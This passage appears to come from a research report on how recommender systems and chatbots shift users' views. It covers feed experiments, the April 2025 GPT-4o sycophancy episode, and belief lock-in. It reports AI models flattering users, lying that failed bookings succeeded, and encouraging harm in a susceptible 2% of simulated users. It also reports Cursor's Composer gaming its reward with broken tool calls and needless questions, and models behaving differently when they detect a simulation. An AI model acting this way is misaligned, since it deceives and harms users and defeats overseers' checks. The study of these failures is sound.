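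The result of a companion experiment is harder to explain by the accounts people follow. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reduced what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), it did this by moving down posts from like-minded friends, groups and pages, including those they had already chosen. Eight measures of attitudes still showed no effect. Perhaps the remaining two thirds was enough to sustain people's views, or their views no longer depended on the feed. Facebook may also never have had much influence on them, since political information and news were only a small part of what people saw there.

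The X experiment does not settle this question, because nobody in it had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect persists by comparing two groups of people who had already chosen different feeds. Users of the chronological feed were somewhat older and more likely to have a degree. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who avoid algorithms may differ in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting more control.

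Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give the explanation some support, because those people also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. However, people who leave Facebook also gain free time and lose contact with friends, so the missing posts may not be what reduced polarisation.

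### Changing feelings within a week

Researchers have also changed how users feel about the other party by altering which posts they see in an algorithmic feed. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four features counted as hostile.

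The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans. Feeds were unchanged for the first three days. Then, for a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds. Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

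People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American society. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the changes may not have lasted.

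Removing posts had an effect here, although switching off the whole algorithm had no detectable effect on polarisation in the other studies. One likely reason is that the extension removed hostile posts from any account, including those the person followed. A chronological feed keeps those posts and changes many other things at once. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources also affected posts from followed accounts, but it selected them by their source's politics, so it pushed down friendly or non-political posts too.

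Rearranging the feed did not measurably change how long people used X or how often they liked and reposted content. If that held in a larger trial, a platform could make its users less hostile to each other with little loss of engagement.

### Does the tilt come from pooled engagement?

The X experiment gives good evidence that the algorithmic feed as a whole changed opinions, but it can't show why that feed favoured conservative posts. One possible cause is pooled feedback. In April 2023, Twitter, as X was then called, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying or lingering on a post for two minutes. If many users react strongly to posts by conservative activists, a model trained on those reactions will show such posts to others. Conservative activists might also have been posting more, or writing posts better suited to the algorithm. Or the company might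 have adjusted the ranking by hand to suit Elon Musk, who had bought it in 2022.

Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Ranking by engagement would produce such a gap, but part of it must arise because the algorithm shows those posts to more people. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 tilted towards right-wing content. Musk's ownership therefore can't fully explain the tilt, though it may have made it stronger.

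*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the effect of engagement. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users. The users then rated the posts in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see more posts like them.

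Posts in the algorithmic feed were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan (0.24) and more hostile to the other side (0.24) than those in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the algorithm's posts overall but wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed, so their stated preferences do not explain why the political posts were angrier.

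Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the same posts, about twenty per person, by picking the ten that each user most wanted to see. Because the available posts were the same, differences between this feed and the algorithmic one must come from ranking. The simulated feed contained less anger and partisanship, which suggests that Twitter's ranking promoted divisive posts beyond what users said they wanted.

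This result concerns how partisan the posts were, not which side they took. The researchers scored posts from −2 for far left to +2 for far right and ignored the sign, so promoting both extremes equally would have looked the same as promoting one. They also studied Twitter while Musk owned it, and any manual adjustments would have affected the algorithmic feed. Pooled engagement is therefore a plausible cause of the greater hostility, but there is much less evidence that it caused the conservative tilt.

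Another problem is that asking people what they want, instead of relying on their clicks, could leave them with a more one-sided feed. The simulated feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on opponents remained about as common. There were only twenty posts to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil posts from opponents. A larger selection might give a better result.

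### Whose judgement counts?

Even a perfect measurement of how a recommender changes people would not show whether the change was bad for them. In the example of the woman and the political videos, the political feed is a poor choice by her original interests, because she would have clicked on only 30 of the videos, compared with 50 cooking videos. But she now clicks on 70% of political videos, so the same feed is a good choice by her later interests. She could reasonably have called the political feed the wrong choice before her interests changed, and the cooking feed the wrong choice afterward.

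Carroll and colleagues faced the same problem in their simulation. They scored each recommender by users' preferences as they changed, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The table gives the average total scores.

| Recommender | Preferences as they changed | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
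| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scores best of the three when judged by users' changing preferences, and worst by either of the other standards. A company that measures only engagement is judging by the first column, so it would rate a system highly even if that system completely replaced someone's preferences, as long as the person kept clicking.

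Judging by initial preferences prevents this, but it also counts every acquired taste as a loss. A man who disliked jazz until a recommender introduced him to it would appear worse off, however much he now enjoys it. A system trained strictly by this standard would learn to keep people's preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to preserve them. They usually favour the first, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

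The third standard is what the person would have come to like without the recommender's influence. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare each user with someone who could see and consider all the available content. Since no such person exists, they use random recommendations instead. But these also influence people, because they reflect whatever the catalogue contains. On a service where most political videos are angry, a random selection will be mostly angry too. In the simulation, users who received random recommendations also drifted from their initial preferences, but in the opposite direction from users of the engagement-based recommenders.

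A chronological feed is no more neutral, because it depends on which accounts a person follows, and the X experiment found that an algorithm can influence that choice. The woman in the example might also have become interested in politics during an election, without any recommendations. If that alone would have raised her click rate to 55%, the political feed would suit her better than the cooking feed by this standard too. The verdict depends on what her click rate would have been without recommendations. Nobody can observe that for one person, although a randomised comparison group can estimate an average.

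As a compromise, Carroll and colleagues add the three scores together with equal weight. The recommender trained this way does far better by the second and third standards, but its engagement score is about 30% lower than that of the recommender trained for long-term engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this "slightly lower engagement", but a company that depends on advertising might consider it a large loss. Using equal weights is also a choice about whose judgement matters, and someone who valued personal growth more than stability would choose different weights.

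Researchers could also let the people affected judge for themselves. In an experiment like the one on X, they could show participants how their feeds had differed and ask whether they stood by their new opinions. This would separate people who had found an argument convincing from those who had simply seen it more often. But participants would be answering after they had changed, and a feed that altered their political priorities might also have altered what they regard as a good reason.

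## What happens when an assistant is trained on its users' approval?

Training an assistant on users' approval can make it more useful, but can also teach it to flatter people. In one simulated study, this training produced a model that encouraged self-destructive behaviour only in the few users who would reward it for doing so. The best-documented real case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later.

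### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users immediately complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

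OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The signals' relative weights shape how the model behaves. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

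OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and didn't blame the ratings alone. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company thought each might have contributed once they were combined.

OpenAI gave no figures, but an invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer about a bad business idea scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

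honest answer = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w.

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0.30 and each of two changes to the training adds 0.07. If the penalty weight b is 0.01 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, the fully trained model gives the honest answer 99% of the time before the changes, 82% after either change alone, and 12% after both. A developer who tested the changes separately would not foresee the reversal.

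Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Neither account describes a version trained without the new signal, which would show how much of the flattery the signal caused.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. The company described that version as more balanced, but it dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the most extreme version, but probably not the model's tendency to be sycophantic.

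### Why the tests looked good

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on prepared sets of tasks, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Users given the new version liked it, and four employees told The New York Times that these users were also more likely to return to it daily.

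The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery. It relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on ratings, so a good result mostly confirmed that the training had worked. An independent check would have measured something the training didn't reward, such as how often the model corrected a user's mistake.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The two accounts disagree about how clear this warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees quoted by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

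The wider public reacted very differently from the test group. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone may enjoy a compliment the first time but be irritated by the twentieth. It is also possible that most users never minded, since the complaints came from the most vocal users. Neither they nor the people who press the thumbs-up button are a random sample.

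OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The commercial pressure to please users remained. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and pointed them to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI took some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust warmth themselves. A setting has an advantage over a rating because it lets one person have a warmer chatbot without changing anyone else's.

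### How strongly do ratings reward agreement?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one using hypothetical situations and the other using live conversations. People rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's.

Users are often right, however, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how far each answer in three public sets of human comparisons validated the user, and whether the user's claim deserved it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one.

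| Type of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and part of it is justified. But on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on competing answers, the preference was strongest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to favour supportive answers in the situations where people most need an objection. Even a dataset where users are mostly right could teach it to reward agreement in general.

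The difference may arise because Chatbot Arena's voters are real users of the site. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that ratings reward agreement more when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Someone whose question contains a misconception will tend to prefer the answer that shares it, even if they don't enjoy flattery. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings from users are riskier to train on than independent raters' judgements. The three datasets differ in too many other ways to settle this.

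Shapira and colleagues also work out when training makes such a bias worse. Their result extends the sharpening formula from two answers to two groups of answers, those that agree with a user's false belief and those that correct it:

new odds of agreeing = reference odds × (average of e^(r/b) over agreeing answers / average of e^(r/b) over correcting answers),

where r is an answer's reward and each average counts answers by how often the reference model gives them. Because the exponential favours extremes, a few very attractive answers can dominate. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, has a reward of 1, while every correcting answer has 0.3. Correction has the higher average reward, 0.3 against 0.1. If the reference model agrees half the time, training with b at 1 reduces agreement to 46%, but training with b at 0.1 raises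 it to 99%.

To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. The same reward model can therefore correct some misconceptions while reinforcing others, and a single average over all questions would hide this.

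Information about the user can cause sycophancy, as can training on user ratings. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points, without further training. This gives some support to OpenAI's suspicion that memory played a part, although the company had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

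### Harm aimed at a few users

Five months before the GPT-4o incident, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) tested what such training could do in a more extreme case. They began with a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated the model's replies. The researchers retrained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the cycle until satisfaction stopped rising.

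At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, agreeing with extreme political opinions, and telling people that failed bookings had succeeded. The users could not see the booking software's error message, so they gave the lie a good rating.

The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic, with only 2% of users rewarding encouragement to do something harmful. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

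This is the reverse of majority amplification, which arises when people with different preferences send the same request. When the request reveals what kind of person is asking, training can find the answer each kind rates highest, so even a tiny minority gets what it approves of, which was the harm in this case.

Averages and spot checks easily miss such behaviour. A tester who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from the susceptible 2%. In the study, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% susceptible users. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped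 the lies, but the trained model learned to talk people out of booking instead.

Williams and colleagues did not study real users, and they chose settings in which they expected harmful behaviour to earn approval. Their study shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible people, but not how many such people there are. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases involved different versions of the chatbot, and they don't show that training on ratings caused any of the crises.

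A few users can also affect what everyone else receives, because frequent raters have more influence than occasional ones. If 5% of users rate ten times as often as the rest, they supply about a third of all ratings. Their preferences can reach many people, since a single model may serve a very large audience. In April 2025, ChatGPT had one default personality for 500 million weekly users. Users can also exert this influence deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed on small models that one user without special access could use feedback to make a shared model repeat false claims to others.

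### Retraining a coding assistant every five hours

Some researchers want models to learn from their users continuously. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) predicts "major gains" from this. Cursor's suggestion tool already learned from users pressing Tab to accept its suggestions, and the company extended the approach to Composer, an assistant that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the method in a March 2026 post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

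Cursor collects billions of words and word fragments from people's sessions with the current version of its model, Composer, and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, checks the result against a set of tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting times fell by 10.3%.

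These gains are modest, but they are better evidence of usefulness than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps an edit has to go on working with it. The earlier suggestion tool also improved after live training. It made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, which works out to about the same number of accepted suggestions with fewer interruptions.

The live training also rewarded two kinds of unwanted behaviour. One involved tool calls, the formatted requests Composer uses to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a failed attempt that contained one did not count against the model. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

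The other problem arose because Composer earned part of its reward from its edits and lost nothing by asking a question. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking is better, even if the instructions were clear. A reward of zero for showing nothing kept poor suggestions off the screen in the suggestion tool, as intended, but in Composer the zero reward for asking produced an assistant that avoided risky work.

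Jackson and colleagues say monitoring caught this second behaviour. Cursor tracked how often Composer edited code, saw the rate fall steeply and changed the reward until the rate stabilised. The post doesn't explain how Cursor discovered the broken tool calls.

### Which of these changes are value drift?

These cases involve three different faults. Users can approve of something that harms them, a few people's signals can shape the model everyone uses, and a measure can fail to capture what users want.

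Composer's broken tool calls resulted from a faulty measure, caused by a gap in Cursor's record-keeping. No programmer approved of them, so calling them value drift would be misleading. The needless questions are closer to value drift, because an assistant that avoids blame instead of attempting difficult work does treat its users differently. But correcting the reward was enough to fix both problems.

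Measuring approval more accurately would not cure flattery, because if people like being told that they are right, a better measure would reward flattery more reliably. The GPT-4o case counts as value drift in the model because OpenAI had not chosen flattery as a goal. Its published principles discouraged sycophancy, and Altman's remark about the last couple of updates suggests that the flattery built up over more than one version. If OpenAI had kept the update after the complaints, the flattery would have become the company's choice.

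A small group of users can make a model's values drift without intending to, for example if frequent raters happen to prefer a warmer tone and the default slowly moves towards their taste. A user who plants a false claim on purpose is instead attacking the system, and the result is misinformation.

Drift towards sycophancy is also harder to detect than drift towards a particular opinion. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a study of 11 models that, in 48% of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. If researchers ask successive versions of such a model the same neutral question, they may find no change. To detect the drift, they have to describe the same conflict from each side and check whether the model's verdict changes.

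### Do real users expose what simulations hide?

Cursor argues that training on live use makes faults easier to find. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they react badly when it cheats, and each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Cursor researcher adds that a model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulated environment, and then behaves differently. But simulations can reveal faults too, since Cursor reported unexpected cheating by a later version, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks.

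The argument is strongest for failures that users notice and dislike. The public exposed GPT-4o's flattery within two days, after the prepared tests had missed it, but they did so by complaining openly, while the ratings had favoured the flattering model. When discussing Composer's needless questions, Jackson and colleagues mention a falling edit rate, which staff had to compare with their own idea of a good assistant. Composer also receives its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That is long enough to discover a crash, but a security flaw may stay hidden for months.

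In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested more directly for harms that users do not notice. They used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The classifier looked for three kinds of conversation: those that could distort someone's beliefs, those in which the user handed over moral judgements to the chatbot, and those in which the user handed over personal decisions. All three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

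When the harm appeared to have already happened, ratings differed sharply by type of harm. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings. Those in which users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted, had much lower ratings and often contained signs of regret. Users' ratings reflected only the harm they recognised, so a company that relied on ratings to find problems would have noticed the regretted messages but mistaken the false beliefs for successes.

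The evidence is limited because people choose which conversations to rate, the classifier makes mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. High ratings also don't necessarily carry over directly into a model's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and found that selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering replies much.

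Asking people again later would fit OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It would catch a message that someone regrets the next morning, but not a conspiracy theory that the person still believes. To find that, a developer has to check the chatbot's claims against evidence from outside the conversation, whatever the user thinks of them.

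## Can a model and its users lock each other into shared beliefs?

If a chatbot learns from its users and they trust it, it could in theory make a whole population confident of something false. Experiments have reproduced one cycle of this feedback loop, but the evidence that it is happening among real chatbot users is weak.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a gardener has noted for ten years when her cherry tree flowers, and believes it usually flowers around 10 April. She mentions this to a chatbot, and the developer trains the next version on her conversation. When she asks the new version, it answers 10 April. She takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident of the date, although the chatbot is only repeating her own evidence. She then states the date more firmly in her next conversation, which also becomes training data.

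In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that such double counting can lead to lock-in, where a belief or value has become dominant and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. In their mathematical model, a chatbot and its users all try to estimate the same quantity. At each step, the chatbot and every user make a new observation with some random error. The users never talk to each other, but each combines their own observations with the chatbot's current belief, and the chatbot combines its own observations with the beliefs of all the users.

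A table called the trust matrix sets how much weight each party gives to the others. With three users, it looks like this:

| | Chatbot | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's trust in | 0 | m | m | m |
| User A's trust in | u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User B's trust in | u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User C's trust in | u | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A trust of 1 means taking another party's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting ten observations' worth of confidence as one. At each step,

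new confidence = own observations so far + sum of (trust × confidence of each other party).

A party's new belief is an average of its own observations and the others' beliefs, weighted by these same amounts. No party subtracts its own contribution from those beliefs, so the same observation keeps coming back.

Let N be the number of users plus the chatbot. If every user gains one unit of confidence, the chatbot gains (N − 1) × m units, and each user then gets back (N − 1) × m × u. Lock-in occurs if

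(N − 1) × m × u > 1.

With 100 users and one chatbot, lock-in occurs if m and u both exceed 0.1. If both are 0.2, each round trip from users to chatbot and back multiplies the confidence they take from each other by 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. After ten round trips, the confidence that came from the first observations has grown about a million-fold, while each user has made only about 20 new observations. New evidence then no longer noticeably changes the shared belief.

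Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three values of the product. At 0.9, the shared beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.0, they also moved towards the truth, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, they settled on a false value in every run.

Their theorem mistakenly uses the symbol for a user's private average, but the proof concerns the combined belief. The average of a user's own observations still converges on the truth, however much the user trusts the chatbot. A locked-in user would therefore have good evidence against the shared belief but give that evidence almost no weight.

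### How much the theorem proves

In the theorem, "false" means anything other than exactly right, so a false belief may be only very slightly wrong. In the example with 100 users and trust of 0.2, the final belief depends mainly on the first few rounds of observations. The equations give it a typical error less than a tenth as large as that of a single observation by one user, because the independent errors of 100 people largely cancel out. The population would be far too confident but nearly right. Lock-in does more damage if most users share the same early error.

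Whether a group of users passes the threshold also depends on how trust changes as the group grows. With m fixed, a million users would pass it even if m and u were slightly above 0.001. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, so a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot averages its users' views instead of adding up their confidence, m is 1 divided by the number of users. The product is then u, and lock-in requires users to trust the chatbot more than themselves.

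Reward models behave more like averages in this respect. Doubling the number of comparisons while keeping the same proportions of picks doesn't change the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. But later training may still make the chatbot sound much surer than its users are, by amplifying majority preferences.

Qiu and colleagues argue that giving each user a personal chatbot would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula implies that it would also make lock-in harder, because with a single user the product is m × u, which exceeds 1 only if at least one side trusts the other more than itself. A chatbot designed to adapt to its owner might well trust the owner more than itself.

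An extension of the theorem allows trust to differ between users and to change slowly. Lock-in then depends on the sum of m × u over all users. Ten heavy users with mutual trust of 0.4 (m = u = 0.4) contribute 1.6, which is enough to lock in everyone else who trusts the chatbot at all.

The theory also assumes that users don't realise the chatbot has learned from people like them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how opinions shift in conversations with language models, gives this some support. It observes that many users implicitly regard these systems as neutral sources of information.

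### Fast and slow updating

A later theory reaches a related conclusion without assuming that confidence grows. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, give each person one piece of evidence at the start. People then repeatedly average the beliefs of those around them with the output of an AI system, which changes as follows:

new output = k × old output + (1 − k) × weighted average of people's current beliefs.

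A high k means the system updates slowly. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how close their consensus comes to the average of the original evidence.

Suppose society has a majority and a minority half its size. The majority should have 67% of the influence on the consensus. Without AI, its share lies between 67% and 80% because people listen mostly to their own group, and the share rises as society becomes more segregated. If the majority's beliefs receive more than 80% of the weight in the AI's training data, the AI always makes the consensus worse. Giving the minority more weight than the majority helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, and only if people don't rely on the AI too heavily.

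A developer rarely knows how segregated its users are or how much each group relies on the system, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for training weights that would improve the consensus across a range of these conditions. Such weights exist if the system updates slowly enough. If it updates too fast, there are essentially none, because the system mostly learns beliefs it has just helped to shape. How fast is too fast depends on how quickly people change their minds, so the result does not give a safe number of days between updates.

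Local systems that each specialised in one topic always did better than no AI, and replacing them with one global system made the consensus worse on at least one topic. But much of this advantage comes from the theory's assumptions that each local system learns only from the group with first-hand knowledge of its topic, and that this group relies on it most.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) also supports less pooling. It simulates 100 writers who use an AI assistant. Their collective diversity fell faster and further when the assistant kept learning from their text than when it stayed the same. In a third version, the researchers varied how much the assistant learned from each writer's own text instead of everyone's. After 200 steps, a measure of diversity was 0.057 with no personalisation and 0.171 with the maximum.

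### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, to play 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an authority that read the group's opinions and returned a summary belief. One of the four topics was whether people would remember Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a US Supreme Court judge, as having failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

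On all four topics, initially varied opinions converged near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight runs with different topics and starting opinions gave the same pattern. In one example of double counting, a simulated person held that Ginsburg's choice not to retire was selfish, and the authority returned exactly the same sentence. The simulated person treated this as "confirmation" and moved to the stronger claim that Ginsburg had failed her ideals.

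The instructions may explain part of this result. They described the authority as knowledgeable, gave each simulated person a level of trust in it, and told them to take an unambiguous stance without calling the issue complex. Such instructions push opinions away from the middle. Because one model played every part, the final belief may also reflect that model's biases. The simulated people received no new evidence, so the simulation could not test whether evidence would change the belief.

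In Qiu and colleagues' theory, growing confidence drives lock-in, but *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) suggests that groups of language models can lock in because most members share a misconception. In its experiments, groups that started mostly right converged on the truth, while groups that started mostly wrong became confident in a wrong answer. Neither increasing a group from 6 to 24 members nor hiding the members' stated confidence from one another made a difference. Qiu and colleagues' simulation may therefore have produced the predicted result through a mechanism the theory doesn't describe.

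Real people may also be harder to lock in than simulated ones. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of AI systems lost variety as they revised stories, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced variety and creativity better.

### Three updates to ChatGPT

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of records from a website that mirrored ChatGPT. The records cover 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. The researchers expected the variety of ideas in users' messages to fall over time, and to fall faster after a new version of the model replaced an old one.

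They used language models to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects near the root and specific ideas at the tips. For random pairs of concepts, they found the smallest branch that contained both. If T is the number of concepts in the whole tree and B the number in the shared branch,

diversity = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log(T).

The score is 1 if the concepts have nothing in common and 0 if they are all identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 means a typical shared branch holds about a thousandth of the tree. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

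On this measure, variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues suggest people may have discovered more uses for the model, which would counteract lock-in. When they included concepts on every subject, variety fell for both models.

The results for updates fit the hypothesis better. The trend in the main measure turned significantly downward at all three dates in the data when the website switched to a new version. But at the latest GPT-3.5 update, four of the six measures showed no significant change, and one of these four pointed upward.

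The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users to check whether individuals' messages had become less varied or the mix of users had changed. All six measures fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant (p = 0.030 and 0.035). The main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). Neither significant result would remain significant after a standard correction for six tests, although that correction is strict when the measures overlap as much as these do.

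The method tests for a bend in the trend at each update, and relies on other influences changing smoothly. News stories and school holidays can begin abruptly around the time of an update, and three updates are too few for such coincidences to average out. Users may also bring different tasks to a new version because it is better at some of them.

Even if the updates caused the falls, the loop might not be responsible. OpenAI had not disclosed the new versions' training data, and Qiu and colleagues had no evidence that any of it came from WildChat's users. They assumed that these users resembled ChatGPT's users in general. An update that only made answers shorter could also have changed what people typed next. Researchers could test this by looking for the same bend after updates that involved no new user data.

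The measure also counts the subjects people raise, so, like overlap in viewing histories, it can't show whether they agree. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain why variety fell. They propose randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run most easily.

Later research has tested parts of the loop separately, but the question remains open. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) describes the full loop as still unstudied. In that loop, AI systems make human output uniform, and that output then becomes their training data.

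### One turn of the loop in the laboratory

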